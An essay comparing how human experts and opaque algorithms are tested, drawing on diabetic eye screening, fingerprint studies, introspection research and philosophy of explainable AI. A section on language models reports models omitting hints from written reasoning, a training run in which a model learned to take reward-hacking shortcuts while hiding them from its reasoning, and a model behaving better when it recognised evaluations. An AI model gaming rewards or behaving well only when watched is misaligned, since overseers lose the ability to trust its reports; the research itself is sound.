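# Whether Human Experts and Black-Box Algorithms Can Be Validated in the Same Way

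## What it means to test a judge whose reasoning cannot be seen

Validation means showing by test that a method gives right answers often enough for a stated use. It applies to judgement as well as to blood tests and breathalysers. A fingerprint examiner or a radiologist draws a conclusion from evidence, and someone who knows the facts can check it. Computer programs now draw the same kind of conclusion from the same evidence. Often nobody can follow how the expert or the program reasoned, so we have to rely more on checking their conclusions. It is not obvious that the same kind of check will work for both.

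Eye screening for people with diabetes is a useful case because people and programs do the same job. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. In England, trained graders look at photographs of each patient's retinas and decide whether the patient needs a hospital eye clinic. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of running eight commercial programs on 1.2 million photographs that graders in north-east London had already graded in their routine work. If the grader and a program both answer "refer" for one of those photographs, what would justify the patient in relying on either answer?

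One possible ground for trusting a judgement is an account of the reasoning behind it. The grader can point to a dark spot, identify it as a small haemorrhage, and explain that haemorrhages of that number and size are a reason to refer under the grading protocol. A colleague can check each step without statistics, and the account can support a judgement about a case unlike any seen before. But the account may rest on mistaken medical claims, or it may not describe how the grader actually reached the decision.

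The other ground for relying on a judge is a record of right answers. If a grader has judged several thousand photographs for which somebody else knew the right answers, and got enough of them right, there is reason to rely on the grader's next answer even without an account of the reasoning. But a record covers only cases like the tested ones, and it doesn't help in telling whether today's answer is one of the errors. How far a record can stand in for an account is disputed, but a record, unlike an account, doesn't require seeing how the judge reasons.

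Many forensic scientists have also treated experience and professional standing as grounds for trusting a method. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists that advised the US president, criticised several forensic methods for lack of testing. Professional bodies replied that training, certification and long experience could also establish that a method works. PCAST (2017) answered in an addendum that these help examiners practise a sound method properly, but that only testing can show the method is sound. It added that none of its critics had proposed another way to show this. PCAST meant a test that gives enough examiners enough problems resembling their real work and counts how often they answer correctly.

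PCAST called this a "black-box test". A black box is a judge, human or machine, whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose reasoning they cannot follow. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), the physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge set out a general theory of such systems in 1963. Applied to examiners, the approach treats education, experience, equipment and procedure as one system that turns evidence into conclusions.

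### Written rules and trained networks

Some programs have reasoning that can be inspected. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scotland has used an automatic grader since 2011 that follows rules written by people. Such a rule might flag a photograph if it contains more than three dark red spots below a certain width. Anyone who can read the code can find the line that led to a flag and argue that the threshold of three is wrong.

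A neural network contains no such line. The photograph enters as a list of numbers that give the colour of each dot. The network consists of layers of units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own multipliers, called weights, adds the products, and passes a result to the next layer. The last layer produces a single score, and a cut-off turns the score into "refer" or "do not refer".

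The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. In training, the computer scores a photograph that already has a label, such as "diseased", and measures how far the score is from the label. It works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight a little in that direction. It then repeats this with the next photographs. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lim, Regillo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the makers of EyeArt, one of the eight programs in the London comparison, trained it on 375,000 images.

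Training produces a list of weights, often millions of them. The makers can print every weight and repeat every multiplication, but no single weight stands for "haemorrhage" or for a referral rule. Training set each weight only by its effect on the total error in combination with all the others, and the same weight is used for both healthy and diseased eyes. A different random start would have produced a different list that might classify about as well. So the makers can know exactly what the network computed and still be unable to tell from the list why this photograph scored high. The procedure also does not guarantee that the score depends on signs of disease. It may depend on anything in the training photographs that happened to correlate with the label.

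Opacity is a matter of degree, though. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. It was the first program that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. IDx-DR has separate detectors, most of them neural networks, for haemorrhages, tiny bulges in the vessels and fatty deposits, and another trained algorithm combines their outputs. In principle, an engineer could see which detector responded to a photograph, but not why it responded to a particular mark. A human grader may well be able to explain about as much, naming the sign they saw but not why the mark looked like that sign.

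### Scoring a thousand photographs

Testers score a judgement by comparing it with an answer they treat as correct, called the ground truth. Everyday work seldom supplies one. PCAST noted in its 2016 report that nobody can reliably estimate error rates from forensic casework, because the right answer is usually not independently known. Testers therefore have to construct a ground truth. For the IDx-DR trial, expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each retina, and a specialist reading centre graded them. Rudnicka and colleagues used the final human grade from the screening service, which they concede is "not an absolute ground truth". In that service, a second grader checks only a tenth of the photographs in which the first grader finds no disease. If the first grader missed disease and nobody checked, a program that detected it was scored as raising a false alarm.

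Scoring a judge against a ground truth is simple arithmetic. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show disease that needs referral, a prevalence of 5%. A judge, whether a person or a program, correctly classifies 90% of those 50 and 90% of the other 950.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls positive | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Judge calls negative | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

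The standard measures come from reading down the columns. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the judge calls positive, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false negative rate is the remainder, 10%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the judge calls negative, here 855 of 950, again 90%, and the false positive rate is the remaining 10%. (Real counts carry a margin of uncertainty, and some examiners may answer "inconclusive", which this table has no room for.)

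Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, can rank a useless judge above a useful one. The useful judge here is right on 900 of 1,000 photographs, or 90%. A judge who called every photograph negative without looking would be right on 950, or 95%, but would find nobody who needs treatment.

A single accuracy figure can also hide important differences in real comparisons. Lim and colleagues had ophthalmologists examine 999 eyes and ran EyeArt on photographs of the same eyes. By their counts, the doctors were right about roughly 85% of the eyes and the program about 89%. But the doctors found only 57 of the 207 diseased eyes, while raising almost no false alarms. The program flagged 200 of the 207 and wrongly flagged about one healthy eye in eight. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since the doctors examined the eyes directly, while the program and the reading centre that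 set the ground truth both used photographs. EyeArt's maker also employed some of the authors.

Reading the table across instead of down answers a different question: given a positive call, how likely is disease? Of the 140 positive calls, 45 are correct, which is 32%. The general formula is

share of positive calls that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

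The share of a judge's positive calls that are correct depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If 90% of a judge's positive calls are correct when half the photographs show disease, only about 8% would be correct when one in a hundred does. In the IDx-DR trial, the program flagged 173 of 198 people with disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it, so 73% of its positive calls were correct. But about 24% of those people had the disease, partly because the investigators had recruited extra participants who were likely to have it. At 5% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 30% of positive calls correct.

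People who know the field well still confuse the false positive rate with the share of declared matches that are wrong. In a 2011 study, fingerprint examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1%. The National Institute of Justice told its readers this meant that when examiners declare a match, they are wrong once in 1,000 times. That does not follow, because the share of wrong matches also depends on how many of the compared pairs truly match. If an examiner compared 10,000 non-matching pairs and only ten matching ones, a rate of 6 in 4,083 would produce about 15 false matches and at most ten true ones, so more than half of the declared matches would be wrong.

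Lowering a network's cut-off raises its sensitivity but lowers its specificity, so it catches more disease and raises more false alarms. Macdonald and colleagues describe the choice of cut-off as a clinical decision, because a missed case and a needless referral do different amounts of harm. Human graders have something like a cut-off too, but nobody can set it directly. The English screening service requires its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. Of the eight programs in London, one caught 98.7% of referable disease but also flagged 69.5% of the patients who did not need referral; another caught 84.2% and flagged 13.5%. On these figures, only one of the eight meets both of the human thresholds. The other seven flagged any sign of retinopathy, including mild forms that need no referral, and the proposal was to use them as a first filter with people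 checking whatever they flagged, so missing the thresholds does not mean they failed.

### Consistency and stated confidence

Two further measures, not in the table, are reproducibility, which is how often different judges reach the same conclusion on the same case, and repeatability, which is how often one judge does so on a second occasion. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners some of the same print pairs again after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography* (2023) found wide disagreement among retinal graders in Singapore, especially those from outside ophthalmology. Agreement does not establish accuracy, since judges can share a mistake, but when two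 judges contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

A program's agreement with itself measures something different from a human expert's. A finished program normally gives the same output for the same photograph every time. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* that their company's program agreed with itself in 95% to 98% of cases across different operators. The variation came from new photographs taken by different people.

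A judge who gives probabilities is calibrated if those probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the photographs that a calibrated judge gives a 20% chance of disease turn out to be diseased. Like accuracy, calibration can make a useless judge look good. Someone who answered "5%" for each of the thousand photographs above would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing diseased patients from healthy ones.

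This arithmetic is the same whether a person or a machine made the calls, which is the attraction of testing both by their record. But someone must also decide what the judge claims to do, where the right answers come from, what the judge gets to see, and which future cases the result covers. The London comparison gives some reason to doubt that all these parts of a test can be the same for people and machines. The graders had each patient's age and eyesight results, while the programs had only the photographs, and the graders' own decisions supplied the ground truth. A score for one program also applies to every unaltered copy of it, whereas a good score for one of the London service's forty graders does not cover the other thirty-nine.

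## Whether experts and algorithms can explain their own judgements

A retinal grader who says "I referred this patient because of the haemorrhages" is claiming that the haemorrhages caused the decision and that it would have been different without them. Testing this claim requires changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the decision changes. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on people since at least 1931, and AI researchers now run them on language models.

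### Asking people for their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected the best-known evidence that people misreport the causes of their judgements. In one of their own experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it.

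In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, learning the pairs doubled how often they gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

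People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the scene's impact.

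Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a decision by working out what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. In support, they found that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this account, people are often right about their reasons because plausible causes are often the real ones, but they have no better evidence than an onlooker. This is a particular problem for expert testimony, because a trained grader knows which signs ought to lead to a referral and would probably name them whether or not they were the reason for the decision.

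The experiments are weaker than their reputation in some respects. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong (though their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports). They concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. If the cue raised the share of "Tide" answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway, and an explanation such as "My mother uses it" may have been correct for them.

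Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way round this last difficulty in a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and at most about a quarter when suspicions voiced later are included. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which could not have been reasons for their actual choice. The experiment shows that people can give fluent reasons unconnected to their choice, but these were quick choices between strangers' faces with nothing at stake, and it does not show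 how often people do this when nobody has switched the photograph.

The main evidence on experts comes from studies that compare the cues they say they use with the cues that predict their decisions. A stockbroker, for example, rates many companies, each described by the same few figures, and also divides 100 points among the figures to show how much each one mattered. Researchers then use regression, a statistical method for separating the contributions of several variables, to estimate how much each figure moved the ratings. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971 and reported that every study allowing the comparison had found serious discrepancies. Participants tended to think they used many cues, but three cues usually accounted for more than 80% of the predictable variation in their ratings. In a study of thirteen stockbrokers that Slovic published with two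 colleagues in 1972, the most experienced brokers had the least accurate idea of how much weight they gave each cue.

Some of the discrepancy may come from the method. If two figures rise and fall together, regression cannot reliably show which of them the broker used, and brokers do not ordinarily divide up 100 points. Reilly and Doherty found in 1992 that many students could pick out their own set of weights from among other people's, which suggests more self-knowledge than the points had shown.

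### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the general attack on self-report by arguing that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how the researcher asks for it. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 has to hold intermediate results in mind, such as 4 × 36 = 144, and can say them aloud while working. Doing so may slow the person down, but it seldom changes the steps they take. If the researcher instead asks afterwards, "why did you choose that one?", the person may have forgotten the steps and has to reconstruct them. Nisbett and Wilson's questions were harder still, because a shopper who chose the right-most stockings has no memory of what they would have chosen if the order had been different.

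Ericsson and Simon's defence covers tasks that people do in steps they have to attend to. Researchers have recorded chess players choosing a move, students solving physics problems and doctors working through a case history. The defence does not cover recognition. A person who recognises a face becomes aware of the name but not of how they recalled it. Practice also makes steps automatic, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner doing the same task.

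Many expert judgements combine steps the expert can describe with perceptual judgements they may not be able to explain. A fingerprint examiner can list the ridge details they compared, but may be unable to say what made the agreement seem sufficient. Think-aloud reports can therefore document much of an expert's procedure while leaving out the perceptual judgement on which the conclusion often depends.

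### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

If experts have such limited insight into their own decisions, other people should have even less, but most people do not believe this. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three online experiments, each with about 400 American respondents. Respondents read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing a video interview, or a radiologist diagnosing a disease from a scan. In half the cases, an algorithm made the decision instead. Respondents rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some gave the rating straight away, and others first had to explain the process in detail.

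| Decision-maker | Rating given straight away | Rating given after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who had tried to explain the process said they understood both humans and algorithms less, but the drop was much larger for humans. As a result, most of the difference between how well people said they understood the judge and the algorithm disappeared.

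The proposed cause is projection, in which people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that the judge does something similar. To test this, Bonezzi and colleagues told some respondents that ordinary people find it easy to assess the risk of reoffending, and others that it is very difficult. After respondents tried to explain the process, the rating for the judge fell by 1.38 points among those told it was easy, compared with 0.48 among those told it was difficult. The message made no significant difference to the fall for the algorithm. In another experiment, respondents who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist also showed much less of the illusion.

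These ratings measure how much people think they understand. Nobody checked the explanations for accuracy, so the experiments cannot establish how well people understand judges or algorithms. After the explanations, people still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Perhaps people know a little more about how recruiters think, since many have sat through job interviews.

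Bonezzi and colleagues ask whether the public expects too much transparency from algorithms. The fact that human and algorithmic judgements are both opaque is not enough to show that it does. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, Young (2022) suggests another reason why people rarely press a judge for an explanation, which is that a long and competitive career implies that the judge's method works, whatever it is.

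### What language models write about their own answers

The retinal programs in London give a result without a reason. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, can give a reason for any answer, but that reason may not be true. Researchers can investigate whether it is by looking at the model's computation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, in which many of the components corresponded to recognisable properties, such as "a number ending in 6". They then followed which components contributed to the answer, and tested their account by suppressing components in the original model. Claude had used two paths at once. One estimated the total at around 92, the other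 determined from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, add the tens. This looks a lot like what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. Claude's training text contains many descriptions of how to add, and its explanation followed those. Its training had not required the explanation to match the computation.

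That explanation came after the answer, so it is comparable to the reasons a shopper gave for choosing the stockings. Newer models also write out reasoning before they answer, which is closer to thinking aloud. The written steps become part of the input the model uses to produce its answer, so they can affect the result, but they may leave out other things that also affect it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option when given the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases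 and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

A model can easily use a hint like that without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this objection in 2025 and tried tasks that the models could not do without written steps. On those tasks, the written reasoning revealed much more about what the models were doing, and the models had difficulty hiding it. Ericsson and Simon took a similar position on people, arguing that a report is most informative when the person needs the reported thoughts to do the task.

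However, fewer tasks now require models to write out their steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI says the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is also less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training can make the written reasoning less informative too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning a good score without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Training favours any behaviour that avoids the penalty, so a model can learn either to give up the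 shortcut or to take it and leave it out of the reasoning.

The model in question, from a small run that did not feed into any product, became more likely to leave its shortcuts unmentioned. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

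A profession could produce the same result in people. If reviewers mark down a forensic examiner for writing that a detective's remark influenced a conclusion, the examiner may stop being influenced or just stop reporting the influence.

### Recording and altering a model's internals

Anyone who holds a model's weights can record every number the network computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and run the same case again. Researchers cannot do this with people. Nisbett and Wilson could not return a shopper to the moment before the choice and move the stockings, so they could only compare shoppers who chose the stocking on the right with shoppers who chose another.

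Changing internal values can reveal causes that the model's output does not mention. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The worry was that the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. At each layer, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers had identified a pattern in those numbers associated with being under evaluation. When they subtracted that pattern while the model worked, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. So the good score had depended in part on the model's recognising the test. (Subtracting a pattern can disturb other things as well, so the 8% is not a clean estimate of how the model would behave in ordinary use.)

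In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted the pattern for a particular concept into a model's internal state and asked whether the model detected anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, so some self-reports do draw on the internal state, though unreliably. The researchers knew the right answer because they had inserted the concept themselves, and psychologists cannot do this as exactly with a person.

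Reading an internal state that nobody has planted is harder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the more information the description must contain. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented that it was being evaluated, though its output did not mention this. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. One network's explanation of another needs testing as much as a person's explanation does.

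Nobody can yet translate the whole computation of a large model into reasons that a person could check. Doing so was the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but Lindsey, writing for the team in December 2026, says it has moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Nanda and colleagues reported a year earlier that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift away from full reverse-engineering.

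Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early on understanding individual neurons, the units that make up a network. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one much-studied image network made sense to the people who first examined them. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of them made sense. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain why thousands of them together produced a particular answer.

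All of this also requires the model's weights. A hospital that licenses a retinal program without the weights can only alter the photograph, for instance by painting out a haemorrhage, and check whether the program's output is still "refer".

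## The case for relying on tested accuracy, and the objections

A hospital can measure how often its retinal program is right even if it cannot find out why the program recommended referring a particular patient. Several philosophers think an algorithm with a good enough test record should not also have to be explainable.

1. People rightly rely on some treatments and some experts although nobody can say how the treatments work or how the experts reach their conclusions.
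2. What justifies this reliance is testing, which shows that the treatment works or that the expert is right often enough.
3. Testing can show the same about an algorithm whose reasoning nobody can follow.
4. No difference between people and algorithms makes testing enough for one and not for the other.
5. So if tests have shown that an algorithm is accurate enough for a stated use, nobody should require it to be explainable too.

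This conclusion is modest, because it allows that explanations may be useful. A stronger claim is that only accuracy matters. On that view, a hospital should prefer a program that is right 91% of the time to one that is right 90% of the time, however much better its doctors understand the second. Showing that explanations have some value of their own would refute the strong claim. Refuting the modest claim is harder, because it requires a case where tests have shown that a system is accurate enough for its use, but using it without an explanation would still be wrong.

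### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for the modest claim in 2019. His opponents expect an expert to justify a recommendation by explaining the causes at work. Structural engineers can do this because they know what affects a bridge and can calculate whether it will stand. London thinks the engineer is the wrong model for a doctor, because doctors know much less about the causes they deal with.

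Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. But some treatments with a convincing explanation have failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that this was false. Another plausible but false theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. In both cases, patients went through harsher treatment because of a mistaken explanation.

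London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use. If medical theories are this unreliable, he argues, a careful test is better evidence than an explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model leads to missed disease and needless tests for healthy people.

He also thinks that a model people can understand may mislead them. One hospital model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of readmission. The link may help predict readmissions, but doctors can't use it to decide what to do about them, because nobody knows how the test result relates to the cause. People who see such associations may treat them as causes and use the model for a purpose it was never tested for.

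London asks for more than accuracy. London argues that hospitals should use a system only for the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and look for circumstances in which it fails. A trial should then compare it with standard care and measure patient outcomes, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

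London's examples show that some treatments work even though no one can explain how, and that having an explanation doesn't guarantee a treatment will work, but they don't show that explanations add nothing to a good test. Radical mastectomy did harm because surgeons relied on a theory instead of testing it, and a theory combined with a trial might have served patients better than either alone. London also leaves out the treatments that theory got right, and we can't infer from the failure rate of new drugs how drugs chosen without any theory would have done.

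Other critics think that algorithms are too unlike drugs for the comparison to work. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that doctors generally expect a drug that worked in a trial to work on similar patients elsewhere, while an image-reading program can do much worse at another hospital in the same city, for instance because the cameras differ. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, compare algorithms with X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because users must know how the machines can go wrong. They also doubt that doctors should be content with drugs no one can explain.

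Grote's point makes accuracy harder to prove, but London can accept it because he already restricts a system to its tested uses. A "tested use" may then have to mean one hospital with one type of camera. The X-ray comparison supports training users, who need to know when a machine fails. They can often learn this from its record of failures without understanding how it reached each result.

### Reliability as a ground for trust

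Premise 2 has a more general basis in reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot describe the process. For example, someone who recognises a friend across the street is justified in believing that the friend is there, even if they don't know how face recognition works. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies this idea to medicine and concludes that black boxes are a less serious problem for knowledge than many scholars believe.

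Grote reports that Durán and Jongsma list four things that can justify a doctor's belief in an algorithm's answer. First, developers can check that the program does what they intended and that its outputs match known answers. Second, they can check that its performance holds up when conditions change. Third, the program may have a history of success or failure in use. Fourth, experts can bring their own knowledge of the field. Seeing how the program works may also help, but Durán and Jongsma do not think it would be enough.

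Grote finds this too vague to apply. The four conditions have no thresholds, and the formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one. A program slightly better than a very poor predecessor could therefore count as reliable. A regulator could fix this by setting a minimum, as the English screening service does for its human graders. Grote also counts London as a reliabilist, and objects to London's account on the grounds that good overall performance may not settle whether the answer about a particular patient is right. The same is true of a doctor with a good record. But an explanation that helped people identify wrong answers would be useful, which is inconsistent with the strong claim.

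### Whether algorithms should meet a higher standard

Premise 4 has drawn the most criticism. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) defend a similar claim in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They think critics demand from algorithms a kind of explanation that nobody demands from people. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee opposed using any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, and accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. A judge, however, only has to state reasons, and psychological evidence suggests that stated reasons often differ from the real causes of a decision.

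Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can explain what something does by its physics, its design, or its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her choice well, and for most purposes a list of her brain states would not explain it better. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to give explanations at a similar level. A program that predicts car accidents, for example, might report that a driver's many trips at night raised the estimated risk.

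People often cite Zerilli and colleagues' paper alongside London's, but it does not go as far. They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and object only to demanding a deeper explanation than people give. Their argument implies that if an official has to give reasons for a decision, an algorithm making the same decision should have to as well.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied with two arguments for holding algorithms to a higher standard. The first concerns Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. To help prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying, in Dennett's terms, that the system "believed" the plane was pointing too high does not help with that. Second, engineers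 can inspect and change a design in a way that nobody can with a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do. They also mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy.

The crash is a good reason to want to understand a design, so it counts against the strong claim. It does not refute the modest claim, because a test with one failed sensor would have shown that the system was unsafe. However, a tester who knew nothing about the design might not have thought of that test, so proving that a system is accurate may sometimes require knowing how it works.

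Their second argument is about networks whose internal features match no ordinary concept. They imagine a network that recognises dogs by computing a quantity such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour of one pixel. Nobody can restate that as a belief about dogs, so the network can be explained only in terms of its design, not its beliefs. This is a problem for Zerilli and colleagues, who expected that algorithms could usually be explained with the kind of reasons people give. It doesn't affect the modest claim, which requires neither kind of explanation. Günther and Kasirzadeh also accept that other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque algorithm, can override their higher standard.

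Uwe Peters defends human reasons in a different way. He accepts that people are often wrong about what caused their decisions, but points out that giving a reason affects what they do next. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with less will face criticism. To avoid this, recruiters try to act on the reasons they have given, so a reason that was false when given may become true of their later decisions.

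Peters draws some of his evidence from later experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they did not make. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had been tricked into defending. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. A week later many still held the opinion they had been tricked into, especially if they had given reasons for it. The usual software for explaining a black box has no such effect. If it reports that a prediction of reoffending depended on age when it really depended on ethnicity, the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. (Language models fit this contrast less well, since a model's stated reasons stay in the text it works from and can influence its later answers in the same conversation.)

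The effect Peters describes makes people more predictable, but not necessarily more accurate. An examiner who gives a bad reason and then sticks to it will repeat the mistake. The experiments were also about faces and political opinions, not professional judgements, and Peters knows of no study that compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. His argument gives a reason to value human explanations, but it does not show that a well-tested system needs an explanation.

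Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that algorithms may be as transparent as people but argues that this isn't good enough. In his view, we can tolerate not knowing how people think because human minds are much alike, they change slowly, and we have observed them for a long time, whereas AI systems differ widely from one another and change fast. His extreme example, from Nick Bostrom, is an AI that turns the whole universe into paper clips because it was told to make them. No human would do that, however obscure human thinking is. Hill's more ordinary worry is that algorithms will discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for.

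Hill offers no measurements, and he probably overstates how uniform people are, given how often retinal graders disagree. But there is evidence that algorithms make mistakes no human would. Grote describes a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Many of them scored well by using text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders. Nobody testing a radiologist would check for that. Hill is therefore right that a test designed for people may not be enough for an algorithm, and premise 4 is false as it stands.

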